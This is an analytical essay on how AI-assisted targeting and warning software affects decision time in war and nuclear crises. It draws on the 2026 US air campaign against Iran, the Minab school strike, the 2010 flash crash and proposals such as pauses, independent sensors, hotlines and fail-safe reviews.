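Simulated crises cannot show what organizations do with the time that automation saves, because the participants have no war to win or money to lose. The US air campaign against Iran, which began in February 2026, gives some idea of how an armed force uses that time. The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another faster than people could follow.

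### Time saved in the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. US commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, a program made by the software company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. Once an officer has a target, the program identifies the unit best placed to strike it and proposes a line of attack and a weapon. After the strike, it processes the damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems.

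The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI can turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Albergotti writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that Maven cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Neither article gives measurements. Both seem to describe the time needed to sort data and plan a strike, not the time an officer needs to judge whether a building is correctly identified in the database.

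The number of strikes is easier to establish. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* puts it at about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
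| First 12 days | 5,500 | About 460 |
| Following 26 days | About 7,500 | About 290 |

The daily rate fell by about 70 percent. The software presumably did not get slower, so something else must have limited the later strikes, perhaps the supply of weapons or worthwhile targets. The first day's rate also depended heavily on preparation, since the two countries had spent thousands of hours building target lists before the war. Maven helped with some of that work, but nobody has published an estimate of how many targets US forces would have struck without it.

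Officials have mostly presented the saved time as a way to strike more targets sooner. Stanley (2026) told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and compress their targeting timelines, listing both together as achievements. The military also brought in extra analysts to vet targets, which suggests review had become the slow step. No published figures show how long reviewers spent on each target, with or without AI.

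The military may have had the staff and time for a longer review. An extra hour of checking for each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 1,000 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 125 analysts. The two main agencies that supply targeting intelligence have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional and other major commands, according to The New York Times (2026). The analysts could have spread the work over the weeks before the war.

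When AI saves an attacker time, the defender may have less time to respond. Cooper said AI helped US leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". A government that expects a war to open with 1,000 strikes in a day has less reason to wait in a crisis, because it may have few weapons left by the second day.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

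Officials told The New York Times in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of the neighbouring Iranian Revolutionary Guard navy base, but a fence built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the two. Central Command officers set the target coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. According to Airwars, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm as of June.

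The public evidence does not show that AI selected the school. Investigators considered whether AI models or other data programs were to blame, but officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts and say the compound was probably on a list compiled over decades. Klare writes that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear, and The New York Times does not include this claim in its account of the findings. All these accounts depend on anonymous or preliminary information.

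Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a less direct accusation, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but sped it into operations and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible, since three people familiar with US vetting told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that older targets may not have received updated checks because of the campaign's speed and scale. However, commanders could also have caused that rush by deciding to open the war with so many strikes, whatever software they used. Agahi cites Minab as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence, which goes further than the public evidence about AI.

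The military had years to correct the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Seven more years would not have helped if the note had stayed in that tool. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained to the defence secretary that the military kept revalidating the school as a target after the analyst raised concerns.

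Commanders may also have ignored a later warning. The software used to develop targets contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, according to CNN reporting summarized in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026). Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites two sources who said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. If the sources are right, this was what Amoroso and colleagues call an induced scarcity of time, because the United States and Israel had chosen when the war would start.

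The Pentagon has published nothing that settles the matter. The investigating officer submitted a report in April, and in July an official told CNN that Central Command needed to look further into failures that went back years. A more thorough intelligence review, which normally follows a notable strike, had not begun by early July. The same official said the investigation was meant to replace that review.

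AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that closer analysis of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check would probably have caught the outdated label if the public map was correct. It would have helped less if commanders were already bypassing alerts.

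The same kind of error happened long before modern AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. A similar mistake during a crisis between nuclear powers could look like a deliberate attack.

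### People as bottlenecks

Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, think human review will fail in a fast, intense war even if everyone intends to do it properly. They compare officers to the heroine of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who wraps chocolates at a factory conveyor belt. She can't keep up, so she hides chocolates in her clothes. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

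Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs five minutes to check each one. The officer can check 12 an hour, so the backlog grows by 48 an hour and reaches 384 by the end of an eight-hour shift. To keep up, the officer could spend only one minute on each target. Faster software would increase the backlog without giving the officer more time.

Hill and Gerras expect people under this pressure to improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing much about each one, accept whatever the AI proposes, or change the system's settings without permission, for example to send fewer decisions to a person. Hill and Gerras quote an Israeli user of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. He spent 20 seconds on each target and described his role as "a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could approve 1,000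 targets in under six hours.

The essay concludes that the military will probably end up letting some AI systems make lethal decisions, and that a system designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than a hurried officer using AI. The first part of the argument is stronger than the second. Long queues do encourage shortcuts, but the essay offers no test showing that an AI system would choose more compassionately.

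The argument also assumes that people cannot take more time to decide. That may be true for a ship's crew facing a swarm of drones, but most of the targets on a list drawn up before a war are buildings that will still be there the next day. Presidents in a crisis make a few large decisions rather than thousands of small ones. Bundling many small decisions into a large one is still a danger, because a president who approves a strike plan with 300 targets approves all of them after reading about very few.

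### AI in nuclear command today

The Pentagon has been much slower to adopt AI for nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, wrote in June that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat". They mention some work on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but say the Pentagon is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Agahi explains that existing US early-warning systems use partly automated tools to detect and track possible missiles, and that people interpret the results. The missile-detection software described earlier would extend that automation, but it would not decide whether to launch.

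Scharre and Depp also see modest progress abroad. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement would still allow AI to produce the warning or write the briefing on which a leader bases that decision. Governments reveal little about these earlier steps, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far other nuclear powers have automated them.

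The Soviet Union's Perimeter system suggests that automation could give a leader more time. It entered service in the 1980s and could transmit launch orders after a nuclear attack had killed the leadership, although by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to approve. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said its purpose was partly to restrain hasty leaders. Because it assured retaliation, as hidden submarines do, leaders could have waited to see whether an alarm was false. However, the system could also have misidentified some other disaster as an attack.

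### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Iran campaign was fast, but people approved the strikes, and no public evidence suggests that rival automated systems drove each other to escalate. Events in financial markets have come much closer to machine speed. In September 2010, the staffs of the two main US market regulators published a joint reconstruction of that May's flash crash. The crash began in the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows an index of 500 large US companies. Prices had already fallen that day because of worries about European debt.

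| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | An investment company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency trading firms, which had been buying, start to sell, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, often with each other, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software automatically pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
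| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies, and it soon starts to recover |
| About 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of large companies reaches its low, nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The selling program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, its target for the next minute would be about 900. If high-frequency firms then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 20,000, the target would rise to about 1,800, even though no new buyers had appeared. The program in effect used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar number of contracts using people and several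 programs that considered price and time.

Each of these programs followed its own rules, but together they caused a price collapse that their owners did not want. Two countries' automated defences could interact in the same way if each treated the other's response as a new attack.

The five-second pause gave traders almost no time to work out what was happening and decide what to do. It probably helped by interrupting the chain of sales and allowing new buy orders to arrive. The selling program sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices recovered. This suggests that ending the rapid chain of sales mattered more than stopping the original seller. However, evidence from one crash cannot show that prices would have kept falling without the pause.

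Pausing also caused trouble that afternoon. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to shut down when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check the data. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed buyers while others were still trying to sell, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. A government that halts its forces to check the facts runs a similar risk if its rival keeps moving.

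People still dispute what caused the crash. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home in London, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders think prices were about to fall. He pleaded guilty the following year. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash on 6 May, but the case shows that someone can deliberately mislead automated traders, and a rival could try to fool military software in a similar way.

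### When a coming halt speeds up selling

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after prices move by a set amount. It is meant to give people time to think, but it can also make them hurry before the halt. Someone who plans to sell later in the day may sell at once if a halt seems close, for fear of being unable to sell during it. If many people do this, they trigger the halt. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this possibility in 1994, and financial researchers now call it the magnet effect.

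In January 2016, a new rule in China halted trading for 15 minutes if a major share index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. Prices reached both limits on the first trading day. Three days later they reached both again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. The rule cannot be blamed for all of the selling, which had other causes, including worries about the Chinese economy.

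Other evidence is mixed. David Cho, Jeffrey Russell and colleagues studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share's price could move in a day. Their 2003 paper reported that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but it found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. US exchanges halted trading after 7 percent falls on four days in March 2020, and an industry working group later found no significant magnet effect. The next US limit was at 13 percent, leaving a 6-point gap compared with China's 2-point gap.

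The same incentive exists in war. A commander who expects a ceasefire at midnight has a reason to seize ground before then. If two governments agreed to pause military movements whenever a crisis reached a certain level, each might rush troops into position as the crisis approached that level. A pause that began without notice would avoid this, but governments would be reluctant to accept one that could catch their forces in a bad position.

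An exchange owns the system its customers trade on, so it can stop all of them at once. The comparison with states does not hold on this point, because no institution can impose a halt on nuclear-armed governments, and each of them would have to trust its rival to stop too.

Exchanges can also undo some of the damage from a crash, whereas armed forces cannot undo a missile strike. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those just before it. Falling prices also attract bargain hunters, which gives a market some tendency to correct itself, while a country under attack is more likely to retaliate. Regulators had complete trading records to study after the crash. Rival armed forces conceal how their systems work, so they would find it hard to discover a dangerous interaction before a crisis or to agree afterwards on what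 had happened.

These differences make the crash better evidence of how automated systems can get out of control than of how governments could stop them. The three time scales also require different kinds of help.

| | July 1914 | Missile alarm | Automated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 34 days from the assassination to Germany's declaration of war on Russia | About 30 minutes for a land-based missile, with perhaps 2 to 10 for the president | Seconds to minutes; in 2010, the steepest fall took about four and a half minutes |
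| Who sets the deadline | Mostly governments, through ultimatums and war plans | The missile's flight time, if leaders want to launch their silo-based missiles before it lands | The people who design the systems and choose their rules |
| Whether people can interrupt | Yes, until the fighting starts, although some officials tried to prevent it | Yes, until they launch, because nobody can recall a missile | Rarely in time, unless they have built in an automatic pause |
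| What more information would change | It might have made some leaders cautious sooner, but would have done less to restrain those willing to risk war | A second, independent sensor could expose a false alarm if its data arrived in time | It would do little for people during the event, but could help designers find dangerous rules beforehand |

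## Design and policy choices that add or remove time

Governments have mostly responded to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that a person will make the final decision. How long that person will have depends instead on how engineers build the warning and advisory software, how armed forces deploy their weapons, and what rivals agree to tell each other.

### A human decision without time to decide

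A president who alone can order a launch may still depend on software for the first report of an attack, an explanation of it and a list of possible responses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would mean here, especially if AI has shortened the timeline so much that people need AI to keep up. A president could approve a strike after two minutes, using a summary that nobody had checked, without breaking any promise about human control. War on the Rocks adds that stopping AI from taking over nuclear weapons does little to prevent unintended launches.

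New weapons can also shorten decision time, even if the command system doesn't change. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) predicts that no government will hand the launch decision to a machine, but warns that hypersonic gliders, which use AI to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That probably overstates the loss for a country with infrared satellites, which would still detect the rocket that launches the glider. Such a country would mainly lose early confirmation by radar, because a glider flies lower than a ballistic missile and crosses the radar's horizon later.

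The same article points out that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first few days, and the Americans later dropped them. President John F. Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing a naval blockade. If he had had only six minutes, he would have had to choose from those early ideas.

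### Keeping the saved minutes for review

If software finishes an assessment six minutes early, an armed force can give its leader six more minutes to decide or act six minutes sooner. It could make this choice in advance by setting the earliest time officers may ask for a launch decision, however quickly the software finishes. In conventional targeting, the equivalent would be a minimum review time for each target.

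The evidence for a rule that reserves saved time for review is indirect, and nobody appears to have compared teams with and without one. During the Iran campaign, officials presented faster targeting mainly as a way to strike more targets, and commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence. This suggests that saved time will not go to review unless someone reserves it, and that commanders would waive the rule when in a hurry. A waiver should therefore at least require a second officer's approval.

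The rule would be unpopular with people who value AI mainly for its speed. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in 2024 that AI can "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In a naval battle, waiting may well mean losing ships. The argument for speed is weaker for silo-based missiles, which survive as long as they leave before the incoming warheads land, so launching at minute 12 instead of minute 25 saves no more of them.

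### Uncertainty, explanations and independent sensors

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that leaders who use AI to reduce uncertainty may learn more about a rival but then have to wonder whether the software is working. It recommends that AI systems report how confident they are, that armed forces use them for narrow questions, and that people continue to interpret a rival's intent.

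The division matters because some confidence scores are much easier to check than others. Developers can test a score for "this object is a missile" against many real launches, but they have no nuclear attacks to use in testing a score for "this is an attack". A warning display could therefore give a score for the first judgment and leave the second to officers.

It could also list ordinary causes of a false alarm, each with a quick way to check it:

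| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| A test scenario is running on the live system | Compare the display with data taken directly from the sensors |
| Communications equipment is faulty | Ask whether other command posts see the same numbers |
| The rocket is on a scientific or test flight | Search the list of announced launches |
| Sunlight is reflecting off clouds | Look from a satellite at a different angle |

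These four checks correspond to the false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1995 and 1983. There is some evidence that people use information about reliability when they have it, since the West Point cadets changed their answers far more often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. But if officers spent a minute reading each explanation, they would use four of the seven minutes in the first time-budget example, so the software should run the checks it can and show only the causes it has not ruled out. The software would still miss any cause that nobody had thought to list.

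Requiring confirmation from a second, independent type of sensor would do more to prevent a mistaken launch. This kind of comparison exposed the NORAD errors. But waiting for radar takes about half of a land-based missile's flight time. An attacker might also destroy or jam the radar first, so a lack of radar detection would not prove the warning false. Planners who want to keep the option of launching silo-based missiles could reasonably object that a submarine-launched missile might land before the confirmation came. A government could partly answer this objection by adding sensors, which would be expensive, or by making its forces less dependent on a quick launch.

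### Pauses and training

The five-second trading pause in 2010 suggests that even a short interruption can stop automated systems from escalating in response to each other. A military version would let software block an attack at once but make it wait for a person's approval before hitting back. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a US non-profit, wants "firebreaks" that stop any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a human approves it. He would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority, so that a software error could not spread from one to the other. He would also bar AI from choosing nuclear targets. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* likewise advises against automated retaliatory launch, which it calls highly risky.

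A pause can be fatal in close defence, where a ship's crew with a missile 30 seconds away may have to let the guns fire automatically. Pausing counterattacks but not interceptions would avoid most of this problem, although the two are hard to tell apart in cyber defence, where the quickest way to stop an attack may be to disable a computer in the rival's country. Governments that expect an enemy to kill their leaders in the first few minutes have the strongest reason to refuse a pause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz notes that automatic launch may seem worth the risk to such governments.

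Pauses should also apply to precautions, such as launching aircraft, because these can alarm a rival. A rival that saw the command plane take off during the false alarm of June 1980 would not have known that NORAD had already dismissed the warning. Requiring an officer's order before aircraft take off would make a false alarm less likely to worry the other side, but it would give bombers slightly less time to escape a real attack.

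Training can reduce the time people spend deciding whether to believe the software, though it does not change the deadline. CSET wants senior decision-makers to take part in testing the systems they will use, and Horowitz wants operators to learn each algorithm's specific limits. The West Point results are encouraging, but they do not prove that training caused them.

Rare errors are hard to train for. If warning software is wrong in one exercise in 1,000, a crew that runs ten exercises a month would see its first error after about eight years on average. Trainers would need to insert errors deliberately, but if they inserted too many, officers might stop trusting software that was nearly always right. Horowitz points out that such distrust would also be dangerous, because officers could ignore an algorithm that had correctly identified a false alarm. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames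 crucial but insufficient, since no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. The people whose judgment matters most also have little time to train.

### One alarm in two systems

Suppose that during a severe crisis, a fault in a satellite's data processing produces a false report of 20 missiles rising from a rival's silos. Two countries receive the same report and have the same sensors and AI, but one has designed its procedures for faster response and the other for longer review. The procedures are invented, but the timing follows the 30-minute flight described earlier, in which radar would detect real missiles at about minute 15 and the last chance to launch silo-based missiles comes at minute 28.

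| Minute | Faster response | Longer review |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The satellite reports 20 missiles | The satellite reports 20 missiles |
| 4 | AI shows one combined score of 98 percent, and bomber crews automatically start their engines | AI shows the satellite reading, notes that radar data is not due until minute 15, and lists possible faults. Bomber crews wait for an officer's order |
| 6 | The president joins the call and sees three possible strikes | The president joins the call and sees three possible strikes and the option of waiting |
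| 10 | Procedure calls for a decision, and the president orders a strike | Officers have ruled out a test scenario and an announced launch, and the president's staff are contacting the rival |
| 12 | Missiles leave their silos | The president waits |
| 15 | The first radar detects nothing | The first radar detects nothing |
| 17 | A second radar detects nothing, but nobody can recall the missiles | A second radar detects nothing, and officers declare a false alarm |

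The AI was equally fast and equally wrong in both countries, but the presidents had different amounts of time to decide. The first had four minutes, and no new evidence arrived in that time. The second had up to 22 minutes and needed 11.

The second radar was worth waiting for. Under the earlier assumptions for a crisis, a 1 percent prior and software that has removed 80 percent of false alarms, the satellite report means a 98 percent chance of attack. If each radar would miss one attack in 100, the chance falls to about 34 percent when the first radar detects nothing and to about 0.5 percent when the second also detects nothing. This assumes that the radars fail independently, so if an enemy had jammed both, the result would badly mislead the president.

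If the attack had been real, the radars would have confirmed it by minute 17. The second president would still have had 11 minutes to order a launch from the silos, so the extra review would not have removed that option.

If the missile came from a nearby submarine and took ten minutes to arrive, the last chance to launch the silo-based missiles would instead come at minute 8, two minutes after the president joined the call. A president who waited for confirmation would probably lose those missiles. A country can therefore accept longer review much more easily if it has other forces to rely on.

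### Survivable forces and launch on warning

Confidence in a second-strike capability removes the deadline for deciding whether to launch, whereas better software only leaves more time before it. The main way to get that confidence is to keep missiles on submarines and have communications that would still work after an attack. The US Navy expects to pay well over $100 billion for 12 new missile submarines. Poorer nuclear states may rely instead on mobile launchers, which AI surveillance could make easier to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that such tracking could set off an arms race.

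A government with survivable forces can go further and stop planning to launch on warning. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. Britain already does without such a posture. All its nuclear missiles are on submarines, and it has long said they are at several days' notice to fire. China kept a relatively slow posture for decades, but the Pentagon has reported that China is now working towards the ability to launch on warning.

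The main objection is that delay invites attack. A rival that knows missiles will stay in their silos until warheads land may think a surprise strike could destroy them all, whereas it would expect to achieve much less by striking empty silos. A strike might also kill the leaders before they gave any order. Kimball, who rejects this reasoning, says its supporters believe they must keep the threat of nuclear use credible in every possible scenario.

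The reply is strongest for the United States, which has about 400 silo-based missiles. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo would use 800, more than half of what New START allowed Russia to deploy. It would still face American submarines, and a single one carrying 20 missiles with four warheads each could retaliate with 80 warheads. To accept that, an attacker would have to value destroying the silos very highly. The reply is much weaker for a country whose submarines are few, noisy or in port.

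A second objection is that if both sides had physically taken missiles off alert, for example by storing the warheads separately, they might rush to put them back on alert in a crisis. The side that finished first could be tempted to strike. The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review gave this reason for keeping missiles on alert. The objection does not apply to a president who leaves the missiles ready but decides in advance not to launch them on warning alone. That policy would be quick to adopt and easy to reverse, but a rival could not see it, so it would reassure only people who believed the president.

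The disagreement is mainly about whether a deliberate surprise attack or a mistaken launch is more likely. Neither has happened, so nobody can measure the difference in likelihood. However, there have been several false alarms and no known case in which readiness to launch on warning stopped an imminent attack.

### Hotlines and incident channels

On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter suggesting a settlement. It took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full because staff had to translate, encode, transmit and decode it. Before Kennedy answered, Moscow broadcast a second message demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a bicycle courier. Informal channels partly made up for these delays. The Council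 on Foreign Relations' *John Scali Has Lunch With a Soviet Spy* describes how a television reporter became a go-between on 26 October. On 28 October, Khrushchev had his acceptance read on the radio, partly to save time.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in June 1963, and it opened that August. It carried written messages by teleprinter rather than voice, which gave each side time to translate accurately and think about a reply. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*, and were not joining the war. Without the message, Soviet officers might have spent hours working out what the aircraft were doing, or guessed wrong.

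A hotline adds usable time by shortening the wait for an explanation. It is cheap, and few people oppose it, but it works only if the other side answers and tells the truth. After a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined.

The United States and China are planning a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced it in September, along with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not answer these questions either, though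 they agree closely except on the name of the technology. *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of the channel as a plan on 10 November.

The United States and China also need people who can use a channel between them. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at a May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva, where the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. If a Chinese drone malfunctioned near Taiwan, an American official would want to hear within minutes from someone who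 knew how the drone worked.

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement under which rivals would exchange information before anything goes wrong. His model is the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which used notifications and information sharing to keep naval encounters from escalating. He thinks it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, though only mildly. A government might tell its rival that it was about to test autonomous boats in a certain area. If one strayed, the rival would have a reason to consider a malfunction before assuming an attack. This could matter a good deal, since people in one experiment were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing when an AI-enabled weapon was involved.

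The notice would have to reach the right people, which Norway's failed to do in January 1995. Horowitz also sees limits to the agreement, because a rival cannot observe how autonomous a system is and it is hard to prove that a software failure was an accident. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. US officials may worry that sharing information would reveal what their systems can do or help China make its own more reliable.

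### Pledges of human control

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Kimball). The pledge rules out a fully automatic launch, which would leave leaders no time to decide, but it does not set a minimum time for the human decision or limit the use of AI in warning and advice. AI Frontiers suggests that the pledge was easy to make because neither leader would have considered giving up the decision.

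Some other pledges cover more of the process. In a 2022 working paper, Britain, France and the United States promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could include the warning and the briefing. Russia told other governments in May 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. But a person who glances at an AI summary is involved in some sense. Kimball complains in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the nuclear states have no agreed definitions and no way to hold each other to account.

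After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a broader principle, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

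The principle would add little time even if both sides kept to it. The air campaign against Iran, with its thousand targets on the first day, would have complied because people ordered it. To protect decision time, a pledge would have to be more specific, for instance by requiring a named officer to review each target or a leader to see data from two kinds of sensor. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) argues that the main international efforts on military AI do not adequately address decision-support systems. The association's later article *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

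More detailed promises would be harder to negotiate and check. Countries can count each other's silos by satellite, but satellite images can't show whether an officer read the sensor data before briefing the president. Horowitz expects countries that doubt their second-strike forces to be the least willing to sign.

### Fail-safe reviews

A government can improve its own system without waiting for a rival to do the same. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called on every country with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews that account for AI. Such reviews are regular and independent, and they examine how to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. The United States completed one in the early 1990s, and Congress required another in a defence law for 2022.

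The Initiative argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as intended and that engineers could test them adequately. AI weakens both assumptions. It may also enter through intelligence analysis or cyber defence, well outside the launch system, so reviewers would first have to find out where it is used. Many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI, and its developers generally know little about nuclear operations.

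Reviewers could then measure the AI's effect on decision time by running records of the old false alarms through the current system, once with the AI on and once with it off. In each run, they would note when officers recognized the error, when the president would have joined the call, and how many precautions had begun by then. If officers using AI recognized the error two minutes sooner but the procedures called for a decision five minutes sooner, the president would be worse off, and reviewers could learn this before a crisis.

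Secrecy is the main difficulty. A list of weaknesses in a nuclear command system would be extremely valuable to an enemy, so governments have good reason to publish very little of what a review finds. Kimball wants them to report regularly to an international group of experts on their use of AI in nuclear command, and to accept independent audits. A more detailed report could do more to reassure a rival that a false alarm will not lead to a launch, but it could also do more to help that rival cause a false alarm.
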